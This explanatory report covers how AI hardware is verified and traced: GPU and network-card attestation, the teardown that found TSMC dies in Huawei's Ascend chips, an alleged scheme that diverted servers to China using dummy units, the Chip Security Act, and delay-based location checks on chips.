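The current version of NVIDIA's list of results has 31 fields for each GPU, including the model, the firmware versions, the state of the certificates and whether debugging is off. No field identifies the fab that made the dies, the company that made the memory, the plant that packaged the chip or the firm that built the board. NVIDIA defines the oemid field as the manufacturer of the firmware, although OEM usually means the company that builds the equipment. In Intel's sample, the field's value is 5703, which is NVIDIA's number.

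Two H100s with memory from different companies could therefore return the same result apart from their identity numbers. Memory from different suppliers might affect one of the hardware measurements, and NVIDIA might handle this by listing alternative values. But the entries in the example file have names like "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1", so an outsider who noticed a difference could not tell what caused it.

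Nvidia could fix most of this without changing its chips by publishing a signed record like AMD's that includes each GPU's public key. A buyer could then challenge the GPU and look up its fab, lot and wafer.

### Blackwell and Rubin

Large AI models rarely fit on one GPU, so customers usually want to attest several GPUs and protect the traffic between them. Early software for the H100 could assign only one confidential GPU to a virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which supports several Hopper GPUs. This mode encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the CPU. To preserve performance, it doesn't encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so a malicious device on that connection could read it.

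Blackwell adds encryption on NVLink. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a multi-GPU Blackwell system protects the model, prompts and output on the processor, in GPU memory and on the connections between them. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation passes.

Attestation has changed little between Hopper and Blackwell. The two generations use the same format for their reference files, and Intel's service checks both. NVIDIA's documentation is sometimes out of date. According to it, one check passes only for Ampere or Hopper GPUs, but that check passes in Intel's sample, where both GPUs are Blackwells.

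On Hopper, data moving between the processor and the GPU has to pass through an unprotected area of memory, so software has to encrypt it first. Blackwell was supposed to let the GPU access the processor's protected memory directly, but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's 590 driver still used the unprotected area for both generations. They also note that Linux first gained support for encrypting the PCIe link and authenticating devices in version 6.19, in February 2026.

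For its newest generation, Rubin, NVIDIA advertises the first TEE that covers an entire rack. The flagship rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has to be attested as one system of 72 GPUs plus processors and switches. This raises the layout problem from the first section, because 72 valid reports don't show that all 72 GPUs are in the same rack. NVIDIA's current attestation results have an optional field listing the physical connections between each GPU and the switches, which should help. But Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, announced a conference talk in June 2026 that listed binding separate components into one trusted system among the challenges they had faced. They want to prevent relay attacks, where one device passes off another's report as its own, and substitution attacks, where someone swaps out a component.

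### How much of the rack can sign

Network cards and switches can also attest, using the SPDM protocol. A server requests the device's certificates, checks them, and then asks for signed measurements. Any manufacturer can implement SPDM, so one program can in principle check devices from many companies. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, the BlueField-3 network processor and the sixth-generation NVLink switch support SPDM.

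BlueField-3 has a chain of six certificates. Three come with its firmware image, and NVIDIA installs the fourth at the factory. The device creates the last two each time it starts, and each includes a hash of part of the firmware. A verifier can therefore get evidence about the firmware from the certificates before requesting any measurements. Customers can add their own certificate chain in a separate slot.

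NVIDIA publishes reference values for these devices in a format called CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest). A page on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wiki examines one of these manifests, for a version of the ConnectX-7's firmware. The manifest contains five measurements. The first is the number 1, in a field that NVIDIA had not documented for this card. Based on the BlueField-3 documentation, it seems to be a version number, 1.0.0. The other four are 64-byte SHA-512 hashes, the first of which begins with f8f6ea6f. A ConnectX-7 with this firmware should report the same four hashes.

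The page also describes faults in the manifest that make it harder to write an independent verifier. The manifest does not identify the product where the format expects it, so software can't filter the values by product and has to work out the product from the file's name. The manifest also doesn't include the certificate needed to check the signature, only a link to it deep inside the file. These problems are fixable, but they make customers more likely to just use NVIDIA's own tools.

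NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* describes the newer card's records more fully. For example, record 2 is a hash of the firmware for one of the card's internal processors, and record 3 is a hash of configuration data for the equipment maker's platform. If one of these records fails a check, an outsider can at least tell what kind of thing has changed. NVIDIA could describe its GPUs' records in the same way.

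The Open Compute Project also sets out how a server should handle attestation. The server must find out which devices are present, collect their measurements, verify their certificates and signatures, and then decide whether to admit each device fully, admit it with restrictions, exclude it or disable it. Each device that attests must have a root of trust protected against tampering, a unique identity, and a startup process that runs only signed firmware. The manufacturer must also explain in writing how the device meets these requirements, though this explanation is still a supplier statement.

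The specification applies to parts that a technician can replace, such as plug-in cards and solid-state drives. It doesn't require every chip on a card to have its own key. Verifying a device doesn't verify the other devices attached to it. A storage controller, for example, can pass messages to the drives behind it, but the server has to verify each drive separately.

Here is roughly how an NVIDIA-based AI rack divides up:

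| Part | Can it sign for itself? |
|---|---|
| GPUs | Yes, each as a whole package |
| Main processors | Yes, if they have a TEE |
| NVLink switches | Yes, over SPDM in the sixth generation |
| ConnectX-7 to ConnectX-9 cards, BlueField-3 | Yes, over SPDM |
| Storage drives | Some can, such as the Seagate drives in NIST's demonstration |
| Memory stacks inside the GPU package | Not separately from the GPU |
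| Ordinary memory modules | Usually not; they report details that an attacker can copy |
| Power supplies, cables, cooling, bare circuit boards | Usually not |

Most of the expensive chips in the rack can sign attestations, but the great majority of its parts cannot. That is enough for counting GPUs, but it is little help in finding a hidden chip on a circuit board.

### Relying on one company

NVIDIA designs the GPU, certifies its key, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. It also runs the most convenient verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. In the first section's terms, NVIDIA is the endorser, the reference value provider and often the verifier. A customer who uses all of these services is relying on NVIDIA to confirm that its own GPU is running its own firmware.

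Customers can replace the verifier. NVIDIA offers software that does the comparison locally, and Google has its own tool, nvattest, whose source code is public. Intel's service still depends on NVIDIA. By default, it checks the processor's report itself and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA. It can use a local verifier for the GPU instead, but that verifier still gets its reference files and revocation status from NVIDIA.

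An independent verifier still protects the customer if someone breaks into NVIDIA's verification service and makes it approve bad reports. It also reduces the damage from an outage. Intel warns that when NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, a combined attestation can fail without returning any result. But no verifier helps if malicious firmware has a valid NVIDIA signature and a matching published hash, whether because a government pressured NVIDIA or because an intruder stole its signing key.

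A few outside organisations could make that sort of attack harder to hide by downloading all of NVIDIA's reference files, keeping copies and comparing them. If NVIDIA ever gave one customer a different file from everyone else, or quietly replaced an old one, these organisations would have the evidence. This would be a crude version of a transparency log. According to the IETF page, in April 2025 NVIDIA's service listed the names of its reference files and would send any of them to an anonymous user. The comparison would be harder to organise if users had to identify themselves, and the download commands in NVIDIA's guide include a key from a developer account.

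The NVIDIA service that distributes reference files also collects IP addresses and information about the GPU, including its unique identity and device certificates, according to NVIDIA's privacy notice. NVIDIA says it uses the data to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting, and deletes it when it is no longer needed for those purposes. An IP address linked to a GPU's identity is only a rough clue to the GPU's location, since the user can route the request through another country or never contact the service. A cloud company may still not want its main supplier to have a list of which GPUs it runs and when they attest.

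The missing documentation makes it harder for outsiders to check NVIDIA's work. Gu and colleagues complain that NVIDIA's diagrams show the GPU's security engines with little explanation of what they do, that most of the important software is closed, and that the patents are too abstract to settle the details. They could not establish for certain which engine performs attestation. NVIDIA's engineers said in a talk that the Foundation Security Processor does it, while the patents describe a different engine, SEC2, doing it. The researchers think NVIDIA probably moved the job from one engine to the other. They add that the choice of engine makes no difference to security, because customers have to trust both.

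The team wrote a program that read all 16 megabytes of an H100's control registers from the host's side, four bytes at a time. With confidential computing turned on, all but 1,042 of about 4.2 million locations returned zero, as they should if NVIDIA's firewall is working. The exceptions may be harmless and necessary for managing the GPU, and the team did not show that any of them leaks a secret. Their purpose is not publicly documented, and the team asked NVIDIA to explain them.

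NVIDIA has some reason for secrecy, because detailed documentation would also help attackers and competitors, but the secrecy leaves people relying on a match without being able to work out what it covers. The forum user with the modified driver asked whether the measurements could be reproduced without querying the GPU. The reply explained what the measurements cover but gave no method for reproducing them. Without such a method, an outsider can confirm that the GPU's hash equals NVIDIA's, but cannot calculate the expected hash from a copy of the firmware.

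## How TSMC-made dies were found in Huawei's AI chips

Outsiders can sometimes find out where a die was made without the manufacturer's help, by buying the product and taking it apart. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses chips for paying subscribers, took apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found a processor die made by TSMC. US export controls had cut Huawei off from TSMC four years earlier.

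### From the teardown to Sophgo

TSMC made Huawei's first large AI processor, the Ascend 910, when this was still legal. TSMC says it stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020, after the United States tightened its export controls. Huawei's next version, the Ascend 910B, came out in 2022. Press reports named the Chinese foundry SMIC as its manufacturer, which, if correct, meant that China could make advanced AI chips at home.

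TechInsights bought one of Huawei's Atlas 300T A2 cards and ground down the processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. The finding that it contained a TSMC-made die became public on October 22, 2024, in Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC* (2024), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the teardown. Reuters (2024) reported that TSMC had already heard about the finding and notified the US government about two weeks earlier, and had stopped shipping to one customer at about the same time.

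Two people told Reuters that the customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo had ordered chips that matched the one on the 910B. Sophgo said that it had complied with all laws, had never done business with Huawei, and had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules.

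TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. That could be true of the customers it invoiced, even though a die it made was in the Huawei card. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC says only that one type of chip made for a customer "might have been diverted" to a restricted company or its product. Reuters could not determine how the die got to Huawei. The US House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei. The matching order is good evidence that the dies came through Sophgo's account, but it doesn't show what Sophgo knew.

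### How a laboratory recognises a foundry

The analysts open the package and expose the die. They then polish or etch away its wiring one layer at a time, photographing each layer under a microscope. They also cut through a die to see the transistors and metal layers from the side. They use these images to measure the transistor spacing, the width of the finest wires and the area of a single memory cell, and compare the measurements with those of chips from known foundries. TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* describes a study of this type that covered the metal layers and memory cells of the original Ascend 910 and identified its process as TSMC's N7+.

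Measuring a die's features can help identify its foundry because the foundry determines how small and close together the parts of a chip can be, whoever designs it. Suppose, for illustration, that one foundry spaces its transistors 57 nanometres apart and a rival spaces them 63 nanometres apart. A row of 100 would be 5,700 nanometres long at the first foundry and 6,300 at the second. A microscope with a 1 percent scale error would mismeasure the row by about 60 nanometres, far less than the 600-nanometre difference. To disguise the die's origin, the foundry would have to change its manufacturing process, which is a lot of work for one customer.

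Photographs of a chip's layout are weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* attributed the 910B to SMIC and published images in which it had fewer cores than the TSMC-made 910 and looked quite different. But Huawei could have redesigned its processor for the same foundry, so a different layout does not imply a different manufacturer. Both foundries may also have made dies for the 910B. Bloomberg's sources described a teardown of "at least one" accelerator, and one accelerator can't show what share of Huawei's supply came from TSMC.

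A good teardown is therefore strong evidence of which foundry made a die, but much weaker evidence of anything else. It can't reliably distinguish two plants that run the same process, and it can only roughly date the die. TechInsights has published no error rate for its identifications, and it provides its full analyses to subscribers. This identification is convincing because TSMC's order records independently supported the same conclusion.

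The work requires electron microscopes, skilled staff and a library of measurements from earlier chips. TechInsights doesn't advertise a price for its newer Huawei analyses and refers buyers to its sales team. The process also destroys the die, so a second laboratory that doubted the result would have to buy another card, which might contain a different die. Inspectors who opened sample chips under an international agreement would have the same problem.

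### How many dies, and what has happened since

Estimates of the number of dies are large but indirect. The House Select Committee on China (2025), citing Reuters, reported "nearly three million chips" made for a Huawei shell company. In August 2026 the committee, citing the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, valued the wafers at roughly $500 million and said "millions" of dies were obtained in 2023 and 2024. The committee's source for these numbers was neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department.

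Dividing $500 million by three million gives about $167 each. That is a believable price for a bare die but far too low for a finished AI processor, so the three million are probably dies. The distinction matters for estimates of China's computing power, because if each processor combined two of these dies, three million dies would make only 1.5 million processors.

TechInsights later examined the Ascend 910C, Huawei's next processor, and announced in August 2025 that it had completed its initial analyses (TechInsights, 2025). By October it had concluded that some components still came from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, Strom reported in *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C*. Samsung and SK Hynix had made the older-generation high-bandwidth memory. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not "a more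 recently manufactured die".

If TSMC is right, Huawei was using up a stockpile. Otherwise, someone was still supplying Huawei and the controls were still failing. A more advanced process in the 910C would have suggested new supply, but dies of the same design look much the same whether they were made in 2023 or 2025. The legality of the memory stacks may also depend on when someone sold them, because the United States added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. That date is hard to determine from the silicon too.

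Estimates of China's chip production will be too high if they count the finite stockpile of Taiwanese dies as Chinese output, and such estimates may have influenced export policy. In December 2025 the House committee cited a report that the White House, when it decided to allow sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China, had considered estimates that Huawei would be able to produce "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The committee objected that the 910C's key parts had come from Taiwan and South Korea, and doubted that China could make the processor at scale by itself.

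Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* explains that US law allows penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, so $500 million in transactions could bring a $1 billion fine. Notebookcheck wrote that the United States had already fined TSMC $1 billion, but the House committee still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026. The equipment maker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC, the second-highest penalty the export control agency had imposed in a stand-alone case.

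### Which record would have been false

If Huawei had issued an HBOM for its card in CISA's format and named SMIC as the maker of the processor die, it would have signed a false comp_manufacturer entry. The comp_mfg_location entry, which Huawei would also have signed, would have been false too if it said China. A teardown is well suited to exposing such false entries.

The paperwork on the other side of the transaction could have been almost entirely accurate:

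| Hypothetical record | Who would sign it | Entry | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBOM for Huawei's card | Huawei | SMIC made the processor die | No |
| HBOM for the die Sophgo ordered | Sophgo | TSMC made the die in Taiwan | Yes |
| TSMC's production record | TSMC | The lot, the wafer, and Sophgo as the customer | Yes |
| Supplier statement about the order | Sophgo | The dies are for Sophgo's own products | No, if Sophgo was buying for Huawei |

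CISA's HBOM template has no field for the company a supplier is buying for. An HBOM covers the companies that contributed to a product, but the missing information here was where the product would go next. Even if TSMC had kept perfect wafer and die records, of the kind AMD now signs, it could still have delivered every die to the wrong company.

Certificates would not have helped much either. If TSMC had put a private key in each die and signed a certificate saying that it made the die for Sophgo, the die would have passed any cryptographic test at Sophgo's office and again at Huawei's. The certificate would have been useful only once an investigator obtained a Huawei card and could read Sophgo's name without a microscope. But Huawei designed the card and wrote its software, so it could have blocked the query. If Huawei also designed the die, it could have left out the key, unless TSMC insisted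 on one.

A die's physical features may show where it was made, but not whom it was made for. Finding a die in another company's product is not suspicious in itself. For example, TSMC makes mobile chips for Qualcomm and MediaTek that end up in phones from companies like Xiaomi (Taipei Times, 2025). MediaTek's business differs from the one the House committee attributes to Sophgo in its contracts, payments and intentions, none of which can be determined by examining a die.

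### What the United States now asks of foundries

The US responded by putting more of the burden of due diligence on the foundry. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, took effect on January 16, 2025. The bureau also added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to its Entity List of restricted firms. One reason it gave was a "risk of diversion to Huawei", according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*.

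Foundries had relied heavily on what customers told them about a chip's performance. One official warning sign was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but the bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal limits. A customer could order a die just below the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts could also forbid the foundry from analysing the customer's design file.

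Under the 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that any advanced logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a restricted AI chip that needs a licence for export to any country. The foundry can overcome this presumption if the designer meets the bureau's criteria for trustworthiness, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company states that the finished product has few enough transistors. The bureau initially approved 33 designers, including NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. Other designers can count as "authorized" if they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and agree to let the foundry report on them.

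For each authorized designer, the foundry completes a questionnaire and sends the bureau quarterly reports with product names and quantities. The questions cover whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it appears on a US screening list, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

Under the rule, TSMC no longer has to work out whether a company like Sophgo is lying. Sophgo is Chinese, so it could be neither approved nor authorized, and shipping bare 7-nanometre dies to it would need a licence whatever it said about them. TSMC can itself check the manufacturing process, and it can check the transistor count with the packaging company. A front company in Taiwan with hidden backers would be harder to stop, because it could present itself as an authorized designer and, if competent, give good answers to the questionnaire.

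For a while it was unclear how much of the rule still applied. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls that had introduced the worldwide licence requirement. In August 2026 the House committee warned that foundries might conclude they no longer had to check their customers, though as far as it knew, they were still complying.

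A new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires a licence for any restricted AI chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. It also stops Chinese designers, among others, from relying on transistor counts to escape the presumption, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). When it issued the rule, the bureau also said that its existing ban on exports "for an entity" based in China covers cases where that entity is the indirect purchaser, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. This makes it clear that buying through a front is illegal, but doesn't make it easier to detect.

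Stricter checks also delay legitimate orders. TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviews them, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. Manufacturers use the affected processes, the oldest of which are about ten years old, to make chips for phones, televisions and cars. TSMC has not confirmed the pause.

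### Foundry records or device certificates

Foundries' records and customer checks would probably do more against hidden customers than certificates in chips would. Very few foundries can make these chips, which is the reason the bureau gives for collecting reports from them. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. Checking these would take a lot of paperwork, but far less than tracking millions of devices. A foundry can also refuse an order before it makes any dies.

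A foundry can also check whether a customer's business explains its orders, which no certificate can show. A customer that buys three million large processor dies should have servers or cards that use them, and buyers for those products. TSMC could also compare a new design with ones it has made before, including the original Ascend 910, if its contracts allowed it. A foundry ought to notice a design this complex even when it comes through an intermediary. The matching Sophgo order suggests that Huawei could still get one past TSMC that way, although Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* argued in 2024 that this was impossible.

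However, outsiders can't check records held by one firm. TSMC earns money from the orders it is supposed to question, and it says its place in the supply chain "inherently limits" what it can learn about the final users. The quarterly reports go to a single government and don't routinely cover the approved designers. Data centre owners never see the reports, and China would have little reason to believe them.

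Device certificates don't solve that problem, since the manufacturer controls those too. Teardowns partly solve it, because TechInsights needed only a card and a laboratory, and a rival with the same equipment could repeat the work on another card. The order of events in 2024 also supports the sceptics. TSMC already had Sophgo's orders in its files, but Reuters reported that it alerted the US government only after an outside laboratory had opened one of Huawei's processors.

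## Smuggled AI servers and the Chip Security Act

The buyer of a finished server can lie about its destination, just as a foundry's customer can. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert American AI servers to China without the required licences. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the server maker Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed that the three were its associates. The company is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

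### Real servers and dummy servers

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the indictment. A company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered the servers as if for its own use. Many were assembled in the United States and shipped to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

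The servers contained NVIDIA's H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The conspirators allegedly wrote false records naming Company-1 as the end user. When Company-1's orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed. They also say that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

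The auditors still expected to see servers, so the conspirators allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas. They used these dummies for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and put the dummies back in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Prosecutors also accuse Sun of lying to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

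Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw had pleaded not guilty and Chang had not appeared in court. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

If the prosecutors are right, the servers in China were genuine. Their GPUs would have signed any nonce correctly and reported NVIDIA's published firmware, and an accurate HBOM would have stayed accurate after they were shipped. The alleged false statement was about who would use the servers, which none of those records covers.

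The dummies, by contrast, had plausible stickers but no working GPUs, so they could not have signed anything. An inspector could have exposed them by choosing some boxes at random, powering up the servers and sending each GPU a nonce to sign. Even if only one server in ten had been a dummy, a random sample of 20 would have included at least one about 88 percent of the time. The inspector would also have needed a list of the GPUs sold to Company-1, to rule out borrowed ones. This is slower than reading stickers, but a GPU's private key can't be moved to a dummy the way a sticker can with a hair dryer.

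### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who co-wrote a report on tracking chips.

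Researchers start by adding up the known cases, which gives a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Indictments and journalists' investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have built statistical models to estimate the total, including undetected smuggling. The total depends heavily on how much is undetected. For instance, 100,000 chips in known cases would imply a total of 200,000 if half of all smuggling were undetected, and a million if 90 percent were. Feldgoise doesn't think anyone knows which is closer to the truth.

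At an assumed price of $300,000 for an eight-GPU server, the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case would buy about 8,300 servers, or 67,000 GPUs. If all of them went to China, this one scheme would account for about a seventh of the 450,000. Other cases are smaller but still substantial. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* recounts a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips reached China in three months.

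NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, a claim that is untenable after Sun's plea. By October 2026 the company was arguing instead that the diversion found by the authorities and the press was negligible compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That argument covers only detected diversion, so it doesn't contradict a high estimate of the total.

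### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exported AI chips easier to find. The original bill would have required location verification within 180 days of enactment (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

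Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed a more detailed and more cautious version for the annual defence bill that June. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products exported to, or transferred within, foreign countries. The 2025 bill covered products in export classes 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. These classes contain advanced AI chips and the computers built around them. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would not have to cover chips inside the United States or hardware that was neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. It also would not have to impose duties on a foundry that only makes a chip for its designer, so the rules would probably apply to NVIDIA but not TSMC.

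"Mechanism" is a broad term here, and some accepted mechanisms involve no technology in the chip. The table applies three of them to a buyer like Company-1.

| Accepted mechanism | Whom Commerce would rely on | How a dishonest buyer might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | The inspector | Stage dummies, as Company-1 allegedly did |
| Periodic supplier statements that every chip is accounted for | A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable | Use a company that qualifies, or corrupt its staff |
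| Signals between the chip and a trusted server | The chip's key and the server's clock | Disconnect the chip or extract its key |

Huizenga calls the supplier statements "attestations", but no device signs them. A US-headquartered company that relied on them would have to certify that it kept continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Company-1 would have struggled to meet this requirement. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed other mechanisms that Commerce might approve.

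The deadlines run from the day the act becomes law:

| Time after enactment | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|
| Same day | Begin assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require mechanisms on exports |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are worthwhile |

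If the president signed the act on December 18, 2026, the report would be due on July 16, 2027 and the final rule by December 18, 2027. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, so the first mechanisms would probably work with unmodified chips. Commerce could waive any requirement that placed an undue burden on American competitiveness if it met certain conditions and gave Congress 30 days' notice.

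The 2026 text has weaker reporting duties than supporters' descriptions of the bill suggest. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes a duty on chipmakers to share credible information about diversion. Under Huizenga's amendment, the final rule "may include" a duty to tell Commerce when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but Commerce could leave it out. If Commerce did impose the duty, companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

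Commerce would also have the power to keep a record of every covered chip's location and current end user, and to require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. This would close the gap that Company-1 allegedly exploited. The amendment mentions the provenance of materials only as a possible research topic, so a chip could satisfy every requirement without anyone recording which factory made it. Procurement laws on origin address that question.

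The act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate's version of the defence bill already included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Pressure to keep it there grew after reports about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean NVIDIA customer that faces a US criminal investigation over alleged chip smuggling. On December 3, the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text had changed little. Congress had not passed the final bill as of December 4, but it has passed a defence authorisation act every year for half a century.

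### Locating a chip by signal delay

The signalling option is usually called ping-based or delay-based location verification. A landmark server, a computer in a known place, sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip's distance $d$ from the server is at most

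$$d \le 200 \times \frac{10}{2} = 1{,}000 \text{ km}$$

Suppose a GPU is meant to be in Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. The area within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur but no part of mainland China. A GPU in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre.

The operator of the GPU can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because the network might be congested or the cable might take an indirect route. The checker can partly correct for this by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply.

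A careful checker would draw a somewhat larger circle, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, and an operator with a direct radio link could answer in 10 milliseconds from almost 1,500 kilometres away. The GPU also needs time to compute its signature. Each millisecond of computation adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius, unless the checker can be sure how long the computation takes.

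The method works best where landmarks are close to the chips and China is far away. In Hanoi, a 10-millisecond reply would be almost useless, because Shenzhen is less than 1,000 kilometres away. The checker would need a landmark near the data centre and a much shorter delay.

A dishonest operator can feed a GPS receiver false signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concluded that delay checks are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

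### Why the chip needs a key

A delay measurement locates the device that sent the reply. Without proof of identity in the reply, a smuggler could leave one cheap computer in Malaysia to respond on behalf of thousands of GPUs in China. The landmark therefore sends a fresh nonce for the GPU to sign with its certified key.

The delay limits how far away the GPU can be, so it also exposes relayed answers. If an operator in Malaysia forwarded the nonce to a GPU in Shenzhen, the signature would still validly identify the GPU but would arrive too late.

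All this depends on the key staying inside the GPU. A smuggler who extracted it could put it in a computer near the landmark and send the GPU to China. Tee and Happel take this attack seriously in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* because smugglers have physical possession of the chips. Instead of a stored key, they propose identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint, a pattern of physical characteristics that distinguishes it from other GPUs. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests.

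That result is promising, but small tests can't establish the error rate for a large fleet. If any two GPUs had a one-in-10,000 chance of having fingerprints similar enough to confuse the checker, a test on a few dozen GPUs would probably find no errors. A smuggler with 10,000 GPUs, however, could expect to find about one that would pass for a particular missing GPU. A fingerprint would also have to remain recognisable as the GPU aged, and someone would have to record it before the GPU reached a buyer who might cheat.

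### When a chip doesn't answer

A smuggler's simplest response is to disconnect the GPU from the internet or block the landmark's messages, so that the GPU stops replying. Neither method requires defeating the cryptography.

A GPU that does not respond might be broken, switched off, in storage or behind a strict firewall. Some data centres deliberately have no outside connection, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, presents on-site audits as a way to accommodate them. Treating every unresponsive chip as smuggled would therefore put many honest customers under false suspicion.

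Inspectors can still use missing replies to decide which GPUs to check. In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 exported GPUs, 500 are in China and don't reply, while another 2,000 don't reply for innocent reasons. Inspectors who chose GPUs at random would find a smuggled one 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if they chose only from those that didn't reply. These numbers are invented, and the advantage would shrink if innocent failures were more common. But an operator who had to explain 2,000 missing replies would attract attention sooner than one who only had to pass an occasional audit.

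### NVIDIA's own tracking software

In December 2025 NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters at the time that the tool could show which country a GPU was in, but would not say whether it would help against smuggling.

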